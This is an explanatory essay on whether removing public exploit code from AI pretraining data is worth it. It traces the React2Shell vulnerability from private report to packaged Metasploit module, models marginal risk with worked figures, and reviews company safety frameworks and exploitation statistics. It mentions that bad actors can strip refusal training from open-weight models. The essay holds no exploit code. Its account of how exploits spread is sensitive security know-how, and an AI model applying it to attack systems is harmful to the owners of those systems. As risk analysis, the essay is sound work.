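# Public exploit code and the value of filtering it from AI training data

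## What are public exploits, and what would filtering them from training mean?

A public exploit is working attack code that anyone can find on the open web. An exploit uses a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend, to give the person who runs it some gain, such as control of a machine. Security professionals publish exploits so that others can test and repair systems, but attackers can read them too.

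Public exploits are also available to the companies that train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from text that comes largely from the web, including exploits and attack tutorials. One proposal for making AI less useful to attackers is a pretraining filter, a procedure that removes chosen documents from the text a model first learns from. The case for such a filter depends on its marginal value, which is the harm it prevents given everything attackers could still use instead. For exploits, attackers would still have many alternatives, and they get them quickly.

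### From a private report to a packaged attack

React is a popular library for building web applications. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta, through its bug bounty program, that an attacker could, without logging in, run their own code on servers that used certain React features. The React team gives the timeline in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025). Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting providers on temporary protections, and on 3 December it published the fix and announced the flaw. The flaw received the highest possible severity score and soon became known as React2Shell.

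React2Shell was a zero-day until 3 December. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker or has no patch, which is a corrected version of the software. In its last few days as a zero-day, React2Shell was known to the maker but had no patch. From 3 December it was an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and usually has a patch, but remains unpatched on some systems. A recent n-day is also called a one-day. While the report was private, outsiders who had not found the flaw themselves had no information about it.

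A disclosed vulnerability receives a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue. React2Shell's is CVE-2025-55182. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a record consists of the number, a brief description and references to other reports, without fixes or detailed technical information. Ideally the description names the product, the affected versions, the type of flaw, the access an attacker needs and the component at fault. An attacker who reads a good record therefore learns which systems to look for and roughly what is wrong with them, but not how to break in. The program accepts that "any public discussion of vulnerability information may help a hacker" but holds that the benefits to defenders are larger.

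The patch reveals more, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the maintainers changed. The React team withheld further details while the fix rolled out, but it had to make the fix itself public, and security researchers began studying it right away. Eight days after the first announcement, *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) disclosed two more vulnerabilities that researchers had found while trying to break the new patches. Neither let an attacker run code on the server, but everyone who had already updated had to update again.

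A proof of concept (PoC) comes next. This is code that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, often without giving useful control of the target. The first PoCs to circulate for React2Shell were wrong. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) warned that many supposed PoCs worked only where a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, and that publications and even some vulnerability databases were pointing readers to them. A real PoC appeared about 30 hours after disclosure. Davidson, who had been holding back the details to give people time to patch, released further PoCs several hours later.

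Attackers had not waited for a working PoC. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* names two groups linked to Chinese state interests among those that Amazon's cloud division saw trying to exploit the flaw. These attempts did not necessarily succeed. Some of the attackers may have been running the false PoCs, and others working from the patch. When the security company Rapid7 first wrote about the flaw on 4 December, it still knew of no working public exploit and judged that broad exploitation had not begun. An update to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that the company had confirmed by that afternoon that a working PoC was public.

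Turning a PoC into an exploit can take little work. Many exploits carry a payload, which Rapid7's *Glossary* defines as the code that runs once the exploit has compromised the system. By 8 December, Rapid7 was seeing attacks on its decoy servers that kept the difficult part of the 4 December PoC, its technique, but used different payloads. One of these installed remote-control software.

The last stage is an exploit module, an exploit packaged so that a tool can run it with a few settings. Users need a vulnerable target and some familiarity with the tool, but they do not have to understand the flaw. A module for React2Shell was available on 5 December, two days after disclosure. That same morning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added React2Shell to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting.

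JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes attacks on a single server in Japan, where JPCERT/CC coordinates the response to computer security incidents. Intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the server on the afternoon of 5 December, a little over nine hours after Rapid7 had confirmed the working PoC. Over the next two days other intruders added back doors and remote-access tools, and the server's logs held suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses. The compromise was discovered on 7 December, when a visitor reported that someone had replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch. The timing is consistent with attackers using the public code, but the logs did not record the contents of the requests, so they cannot establish which code the attackers used.

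The stages do not always come in this order. PHP2Shell is the nickname of a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026), citing the PHP Foundation's statement, reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024. The fix stalled for months, AI-assisted research in August 2026 proved how serious the problem was, and the patches came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, when the flaw was still a zero-day, and mass activity to shortly after the patches.

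### Where the material collects

Much of this code ends up in well-known places such as Exploit-DB, a free archive of exploits and PoCs that the training company OffSec runs as a non-profit service. Its contents come from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* says the archive is for vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report what they find.

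Metasploit is an open-source penetration-testing platform, and its modules are the best-known packaged exploits. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* promises "access to the latest exploit code" and weekly updates with new modules. Attack tutorials explain how to use such tools and why the attacks work. For example, OffSec's *Modules and Locations*, a publicly available lesson, shows where Metasploit stores each kind of module and what each kind does.

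All of this exists for defenders at least as much as for attackers, so a filter would remove documents that a security team might want its own AI assistant to know.

### What a model has learned and what it can look up

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of a language model's training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's output. These adjustments leave the model with general skills, many facts and some passages it can reproduce nearly word for word, but not a stored collection of the documents.

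Retrieval brings outside material, such as a web page or an exploit, into the text a model works from during a task. A user can paste the material in, or the model can run a search and open the results. Unlike training, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the material after the task ends.

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 learned nothing about React2Shell in training, whether or not anyone filtered the data. With a search tool, the same model can open the advisory, the patch and the PoC as easily as a person can.

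A pretraining filter affects only a model's weights. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, built one for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to remove the harmful text, then trained models from scratch on what remained. A filter for exploits would follow the same steps. A developer has to apply it before training begins because it works by controlling what the model first learns.

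Filtering is attractive because its protection is durable. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a finished model to decline dangerous requests. The researcher Kyle O'Brien points out that this leaves the unsafe knowledge in the weights, and that bad actors can easily remove the refusals from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without the developer's oversight. Removing refusals doesn't expose dangerous material if the model never learned it.

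Filtering exploits from a model's training data has several limits. It does not remove them from the web or from models that other developers trained on unfiltered text. Documents that the classifier misses stay in the training data, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further on exploits. A capable model might also use ordinary programming skill to work out an attack from a patch. Most importantly, filtering does not affect what a model can retrieve while in use, although experiments are needed to determine how well a filtered model can use material it was not trained on.

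### An early proposal for a broad filter

*On excluding dangerous information from training* (Ben Moshe, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues explicitly for filtering training data to keep cybersecurity knowledge, and knowledge that could enable biological attacks, out of the most advanced models. Shay Ben Moshe's profile there mentions a recent doctorate in mathematics and a significant background in cybersecurity research.

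The cybersecurity list covers specific vulnerabilities and exploits ("e.g. all CVEs"), as well as whole classes of vulnerability. It also includes exploitation techniques, the operating system and compiler protections against them, and tools such as Metasploit, reverse-engineering programs and bug-finding programs. Ben Moshe thought two other items were more debatable: the source code of especially exposed software, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic, and technical accounts of real incidents.

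Ben Moshe expected filtering to be easy and to have few drawbacks. A small language model could learn to recognise the material, and the filter could miss a few documents because models at the time needed many examples to learn anything. The material was also narrow and self-contained, so a model would lose little else without it. Penetration testers and armed forces that wanted such abilities could train their own specialised models.

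According to the post, exclusion would "significantly raise the bar" for misuse, because a malicious actor would have to train an advanced model independently, or obtain the weights of one and train it further, and both take know-how, money and time. An easier route, which the post omits, is to give the filtered model the excluded pages while it works. The point about stray documents doesn't apply to this route, since a model that reads an exploit in its context may need only one copy.

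Ben Moshe did consider retrieval, but in a separate argument about AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own. Ben Moshe wrote that, to get round the filter, such a system would have to be agentic enough, and good enough at learning on the spot, to pick up the material from a source such as the internet, or capable enough to invent it. Both abilities seemed further off than the point at which models would otherwise become dangerous, so a filter could give safety researchers more time. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but models that search the web and carry out long tasks by themselves are now ordinary products. Any time a filter might have gained because models couldn't look the material up has largely run out.

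The main objection in the comments under the post was that a model without cybersecurity knowledge would write insecure code. The commenter argued that people would put this code on the internet without a competent review, letting criminals take over the computers running it. At best, the model would warn users about its limits, but users in a hurry would ignore the warning. The commenter thought that leaving all code out of the training data would at least avoid creating a model that appears to solve the problem but causes a worse one.

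Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking code require different knowledge. Developers need to know the common kinds of vulnerability and how to avoid them, and this "probably should be kept in the dataset", at least for models that write code. They don't need to know exploitation techniques, because compilers and operating systems supply the protections without the developer's involvement. Ben Moshe also thought that knowing the particular vulnerabilities of the past few years doesn't help with writing safe code, but makes one-day exploitation possible. At least one reader said in the thread that the answer had convinced them.

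The reply also narrowed the proposal. The original list of material to filter had included information about classes of vulnerability, and the reply put much of that back into the training data for the models where hacking ability matters most. The clearest remaining target is the record of specific, recent flaws and the code that exploits them. This is also the material that defenders publish fastest and archive most carefully, and the newest part of it falls after a model's knowledge cutoff anyway.

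The simplest argument against a broad filter is that public exploits remain available to anyone, even if one model never learned them. On 5 December 2025, for example, an attacker could download a React2Shell module for free and use it without any AI. Such an attack is part of the baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the model or the material in question, and only risk above the baseline counts as added risk. A filter could at most reduce uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's results, and an attacker who wants that help can find the public code and paste it into the model. If this argument is right, a filter could make a difference only for techniques that nobody has published yet.

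## How is the marginal value of a filter worked out?

A filter can still have value when exploit code is public. An attacker who pastes that code into a filtered model might do nearly as well as one with an unfiltered model, or much worse. The filter's value depends on the size of that gap, how many attackers face it, and how much damage they do when they succeed.

### The calculation

Attackers differ in skill and in what they want, so an analyst has to treat each class of attacker separately. One class might be novices who run packaged tools, and another might be criminal groups that extort money from companies. Each class needs four numbers:

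- N, the number of attacks its members attempt in a year
- H, the average harm from a successful attack
- u, the share of attempts that succeed when the unfiltered model is available
- f, the share that succeed when only the filtered model is available

The class causes harm of N × H × u with the unfiltered model and N × H × f with the filtered one. The marginal value of the filter, M, is the difference between the two, added up over all classes (the Σ in the formula):

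M = Σ N × H × (u − f)

Attackers must still have everything else they could use when u and f are measured, including search engines, public exploits and other developers' models. If D is how much filtering harms defenders, the filter is worth having only when M is greater than D.

An example with invented figures shows why the other resources matter. Suppose that one class of attackers makes 1,000 attempts. With the unfiltered model, 6% succeed with or without web access, because the model learned the relevant exploits in training. With the filtered model, 3% succeed without web access and 5.5% succeed with it. A tester who compares the two models without web access counts 60 successes against 30 and concludes that the filter prevents 30. Real attackers have web access, so the filter reduces their successes from 60 to 55 and prevents 5.

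The error can reverse the decision. If each success costs its victim $20,000, the filter appears to save $600,000 but actually saves $100,000. If defenders lose $150,000 because the filter makes their own assistants less useful, it does more harm than good. The result changes again if there is also a second, skilled class of attackers that makes 50 attempts and does $2 million of damage with each success. If the filter cuts this class's success rate from 20% to 19.8%, it prevents a tenth of a success on average, which saves $200,000. The total saving is then $300,000, which is more than the defenders lose. The skilled class accounts for two-thirds of that saving, although it makes only one-twentieth as many attempts as the first class.

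Small gaps are also hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 750 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 6% to 3%. Detecting a drop from 6% to 5.5% would take about 34,000 attempts with each model. A study of ordinary size that finds no significant difference between the models therefore can't rule out a small benefit, which could still matter if there are many attempts or each success does great harm.

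The formula assumes that the filter changes only the success rate, but it might also deter some attackers. If the extra work of finding and pasting in exploits cut the first class's attempts from 1,000 to 900, a success rate of 5.5% would give 49.5 successes, and the filter would prevent 10.5 instead of 5. An analyst who expects such effects should calculate the total harm separately for each model, with its own N and H, and then subtract.

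### Choosing the baseline

To estimate f, an analyst has to decide what attackers would use instead of the unfiltered model. The table extends the invented example to several possible baselines.

| What the attacker has instead | Success rate | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Shortfall from the unfiltered model's 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 1% | 10 | 50 |
| A search engine, no AI | 2% | 20 | 40 |
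| The filtered model alone | 3% | 30 | 30 |
| The filtered model with browsing | 5.5% | 55 | 5 |
| Another developer's unfiltered model, with browsing | 5.8% | 58 | 2 |

The comparisons against having no AI measure uplift and suit someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. They make a filter look more valuable than it is, because an attacker with a filtered model still has a capable programming assistant.

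If attackers stay with the filtered model and let it browse, the filter prevents 5 successes. If they all switch to the other developer's model, it prevents 2. Attackers who knew all the options and could use any of them would choose the best one left, so the last row would apply. But some will lack an account with the other developer or won't know which model is better. If half the attackers switched, the filter would prevent 3.5 successes on average.

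### A six-step framework for marginal risk

The best-known method for this kind of comparison comes from a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that such models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They argued that without a stated baseline, researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet.

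Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Establish the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
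6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For a filter on exploits, the free modules and archives belong in the second step. Patching belongs in the third and fifth, since an exploit for React2Shell is useless against a server whose owner has installed the fix. The fourth step corresponds to estimating u − f. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones, so the framework can accommodate any row of the table, but it has no rule for choosing among them.

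Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that those six were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then analyzed automated vulnerability detection themselves and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Other automatic tools had long been available to attackers, including Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models. Defenders could also use language models to improve their own fuzzing. It was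 unclear whether closed models were much safer, since a developer who monitors requests can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.

Kapoor and colleagues stated that this finding assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. A year later, in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) assessed marginal risk at each stage of a cyberattack and argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The computer scientist Dawn Song is an author of both papers. Guo and colleagues cited real attackers who had begun to use language models to look for vulnerabilities, although most work on exploitation was still confined to research, with few public reports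 of real use. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks had grown.

The capability itself has changed even more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is a closed model, so the announcement does not directly contradict the 2024 finding about open ones. But it is no longer safe to assume that better models would leave the balance roughly as it was. The six steps have held up better than the 2024 finding, which should not be used as evidence of low risk today. That finding also concerned discovering flaws, which is a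 different task from exploiting flaws that someone has already published.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by leading state agencies. For each, they estimated the expected economic damage per year using the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. N in the formula above is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts per attacker.

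To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the overall chance is the product of each step's chance, given that the step before succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 40% chance of spreading through it and a 60% chance of encrypting the files. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%. If a filter removed knowledge that mattered only for getting in, and cut that chance to 45%, the overall chance would fall to 10.8%. Testing only the first step would show a drop of five percentage points, but the chance of the whole attack succeeding would drop by 1.2 points.

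The baseline describes a world where attackers have no AI, or none that noticeably helps them. Murray and colleagues built it from case studies and from statistics published by government agencies, police forces, security companies and the specialist press. Most of the figures covered about the previous two or three years, before attackers widely adopted AI, and an expert reviewed each scenario. The attackers in those records already had search engines and public exploits, so the baseline resembles the "search engine, no AI" row of the table.

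Murray and colleagues assumed that no AI in this baseline world could solve even the easiest benchmark task they used. As evidence, they noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, in May 2024, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a set built from 40 real vulnerabilities, in February 2025. Those scores are low but not zero. If some of the recorded attackers did get useful help from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too small.

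The uplift estimates come from experts, who were asked what an AI system's benchmark results would mean for real attacks. An expert might be told that an AI can complete a certain Cybench task, and would then estimate the chance that a criminal group using that AI succeeds at a particular step. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, in which a ransomware group attacks small companies through software exposed to the internet. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, they estimated again. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round.

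Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too much expert time, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values. A simulation then drew values from the estimates many times to show how uncertainty in each factor affected the estimate of total damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this result does not mean that it helps with seven-ninths of all attacks. In some scenarios AI increased the number of attacks, and in others it made them more likely to succeed or more damaging. Getting into a system, a step where public exploits are often used, was among the three tactics where AI helped most.

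The estimates are too uncertain to settle a question about filters. Where both human and simulated experts estimated the chance of success at each step, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' predicted rise in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

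They also compared full access to an AI system with no AI. Valuing a filter would require repeating the exercise for a filtered model that can browse, then subtracting one uncertain total from another. A difference as small as the one in the invented example would be undetectable given how much the experts disagreed. The method is more useful for showing which factors a filter would have to change. Measuring the size of the change would require testing filtered and unfiltered models directly.

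### What OpenAI and Meta count as added risk

AI companies use similar comparisons when they decide which dangers require special safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it. One is that the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without access to frontier AI. The criterion takes account of scale, cost and who the attacker is. Breaking into one server with a Metasploit module is not a new outcome for a novice, but breaking into thousands of well-run companies at low cost might be, even if every exploit involved was public.

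The wording leaves the date of the baseline unclear. "Currently" and "existing" refer to the present, but the example refers to 2021. This matters for public exploits because the React2Shell module is an existing tool today but did not exist in 2021. The wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do.

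Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks on Meta's list. A public exploit makes that test very hard to meet, because an attacker who can download the exploit doesn't need the model. Under the successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such an attack. "Uniquely enable" is now only one of two routes to the "Critical" threshold, and it applies only if Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release.

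The cyber scenarios in the new document describe attacks that take significantly less money or time than they would without frontier AI. A model that greatly reduced the money or time needed to use public exploits on a large scale could therefore count, although the exploits themselves are free. Meta also has a "net new" criterion, nearly identical to OpenAI's but without the reference to 2021.

Both companies reserve these tests for catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A filter that prevented many ordinary intrusions could have a high marginal value without affecting whether a model crosses either company's threshold.

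### When each release raises the baseline

Critics can object that marginal comparisons make a growing danger look small. Suppose attackers with a search engine succeed 2% of the time, and eight successive model releases each raise that rate by half a percentage point. Each release adds only 5 successes per 1,000 attempts over its predecessor, but together they add 40. A filter on the eighth model can prevent at most 5 of those 40 while attackers can still use the seventh, so a developer who considers 5 too few to justify a filter would reject one at every release.

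The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, raises a related difficulty in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It warns that fixed thresholds are hard to set because today's advanced capability "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future", so the standard for what counts as extreme keeps moving. The objection about small steps goes further, because it implies that the companies' own releases help to move that standard.

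One reply is to use a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Murray and colleagues do with attackers who lack AI. Against a fixed baseline, the eighth release in the example adds 40 successes. But a filter on the eighth model still prevents at most 5, because attackers who lose access to one model won't go back to working as they did in 2021. The fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total and whether a broader response is necessary, but working out what a particular filter would achieve now requires the moving baseline.

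A fixed baseline also needs care because defences change. Exploits that worked in 2021 may fail against systems that have since been patched, so the 2021 success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker with the same tools could do today.

### When other developers do not filter

Each developer can also truthfully say that its own filter would achieve little if the others don't filter. In the table, attackers get 60 successes with the first developer's unfiltered model and 58 with its rival's. If only the first developer filters, attackers move to the rival's model and the filter prevents 2 successes. If only the rival filters, its filter prevents none, because attackers already do better with the first developer's model. If both developers filter, attackers' success rate is 5.5% and the two filters together prevent 5 successes. If retrieval were useless to attackers, their success rate with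 both filters in place would be 3%, and the filters would together prevent 30 successes. The first developer's filter alone would still prevent only 2.

OpenAI's framework uses this reasoning. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on the ground that the rival has raised the baseline risk and OpenAI's safeguards can now achieve less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition meant to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety".

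These conditions limit the problem but don't remove it. If two companies each promise only to stay a little safer than the other, neither has to lower its standards first. But a third company that has made no such promise can lead both to lower theirs. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted that some of the criticisms of OpenAI there applied to other companies too, and added that "Reality does not grade on a curve." An attack does the same damage no matter how many developers could have helped to prevent it.

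The better reply is to value the filters jointly, as a rule that all developers would follow, and then ask who could establish it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show where companies need to coordinate but can't make them do it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among the leading companies on the pace of development, and for government measures to change their incentives. A common rule on training data would need something similar.

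Even a rule that every developer obeyed would leave older models in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Attackers could keep using open-weight models that learned from exploits published before the rule, and could give them newer exploits through retrieval.

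## If exploit code is public, can every attacker already use it?

Most of the evidence contradicts the assumption behind the simplest argument against a filter, that anyone who can download an exploit can also use it. There is no record of any attack for most published exploits, and even experienced researchers often fail to make a published PoC work from its instructions alone. But publication still helps attackers, and language models can now do some of the work between downloading an exploit and breaking into a system.

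### How often attackers use public exploits

The best data come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, so that defenders know what to patch first. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version. To build it, the researchers studied 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 and found that attackers had exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within twelve months. The rate was 16.5% for the 2,212 with code in Exploit-DB, and 37.1% for the 283 with an exploit module in Metasploit or one of two similar toolkits.

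Two other studies used different periods and sources. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covered 2009 to 2018 and found published code for about 9,700 vulnerabilities, attacks on about 4,200, and both for about 2,100. The seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), which Kenna Security commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, covered 2017 to 2020. The table compares all three studies. Some of its percentages were calculated from the published totals.

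| Study | Vulnerabilities covered | Attacked, with public code | Attacked, without public code | Share of attacked vulnerabilities that had no public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | 25,159 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 60% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2020 | about 76,000 | 22% | 3% | 50% |
| Kenna Security, 2021 | 59,695 | 20% | 2.6% | 65% |

In each study, about four-fifths of the vulnerabilities with public code had no recorded attack. At least half of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited had no public code. Some attackers write or buy exploits, and some flaws, especially in websites, are simple enough to exploit without prepared code.

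Exploit modules have a much stronger link with attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes the third version of EPSS, covers all 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022. In December 2022 alone, sensors recorded activity against 60.5% of those with a Metasploit module, compared with about 4% of all vulnerabilities. Part of the reason is probably that a module saves its user most of the work. But Metasploit's developers also choose what to package, and they have good reason to favor flaws that are in widely used software and can be exploited reliably. Even so, 85% of the vulnerabilities with activity that month had no module.

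More recent figures suggest that the supply of code has grown faster than its use. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. That year it added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to be exploited, and just under half, about 420, had 2025 identifiers. Even if all 420 had public code, attackers had exploited only about 4% of the 10,480 by the end of the year. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them. It is also low because some of the code is useless. VulnCheck links much of the growth to AI-generated PoCs, some of which do not work or are misleading.

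All of these counts depend on what sensors can detect. Most sensors compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns written to recognise particular attacks, so they miss any attack without a signature. They detect attacks over the internet better than attacks from inside a network. The EPSS data also count attempts, including those against systems that never had the flaw. So some exploits with no recorded attack have probably been used, and many recorded attacks failed.

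The label "exploited" also covers vulnerabilities that are exploited on very different scales. According to the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited vulnerabilities never show up at more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than 10% of organisations.

### Whether publication leads to more attacks

The first EPSS model estimates how much public code changes the prediction for a vulnerability. It adds up points for sixteen features, including the software's maker, the type of flaw and whether exploit code exists, and converts the total L into a probability:

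p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Published code adds 1.50 to L, which multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.5. An exploit module adds 2.00, which multiplies them by about 7.4. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote-desktop software that let attackers run their own code. It had both published code and a module, and its L of 2.984 gives a 95% chance of exploitation within a year. Without the 3.50 points those two add, the formula gives 37%.

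That drop from 95% to 37% is a difference between two predictions, and it doesn't measure the effect of withholding the code. The model accounts for the software's maker but not for how many machines run the product or how easy the flaw is to exploit. A flaw that is easy to exploit and present on millions of machines attracts both researchers and criminals. Researchers also sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun. And public code for a flaw makes it easier to write a detection signature, so sensors may be more likely to notice attacks on those flaws.

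Kenna Security reported that, among exploited vulnerabilities, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, those with public code had nearly 30 times as much activity. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first.

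The report tested two innocent explanations for the 98 days. One was that early code pushed defenders to act sooner, but they took 63 days on average to fix those flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first. The other was that early code only helped sensors notice attacks that were already under way. Detections should then have jumped as soon as signatures arrived, but less than 0.2% of the recorded activity fell on the first day of a signature's deployment. The report's claim to have ruled out every other explanation goes too far. Flaws whose code appears before a patch may be more attractive to attackers, or may be in products whose makers are slow to respond, and neither test addresses these possibilities.

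Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham studied a related question in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (*Information Systems Research*, 2015). They compared vulnerabilities announced to everyone at once with vulnerabilities first reported privately to the maker or to security companies. According to their summary in LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham think the attacks ended sooner because defenders responded faster and the attacks stopped working.

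The effect was larger when many vulnerabilities were being disclosed at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff. The study covers disclosures with and without exploit code, so it can't isolate the effect of the code. But it shows why a rise in attacks just after publication is a poor measure of the total harm. The same caution applies to a much-cited finding by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, which *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises. They identified 18 zero-days in data from 11 million computers and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws before then, so the finding is no reason to expect the same jump for an ordinary vulnerability.

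Attackers have time to use public code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 vulnerabilities and found that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Of those that ever got code, half had it within two days, though a few that took much longer raised the average to 91 days. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the median delay on the code-sharing site GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. Companies patch far more slowly. Research cited by Jacobs and colleagues (2023) found that the typical company fixes about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

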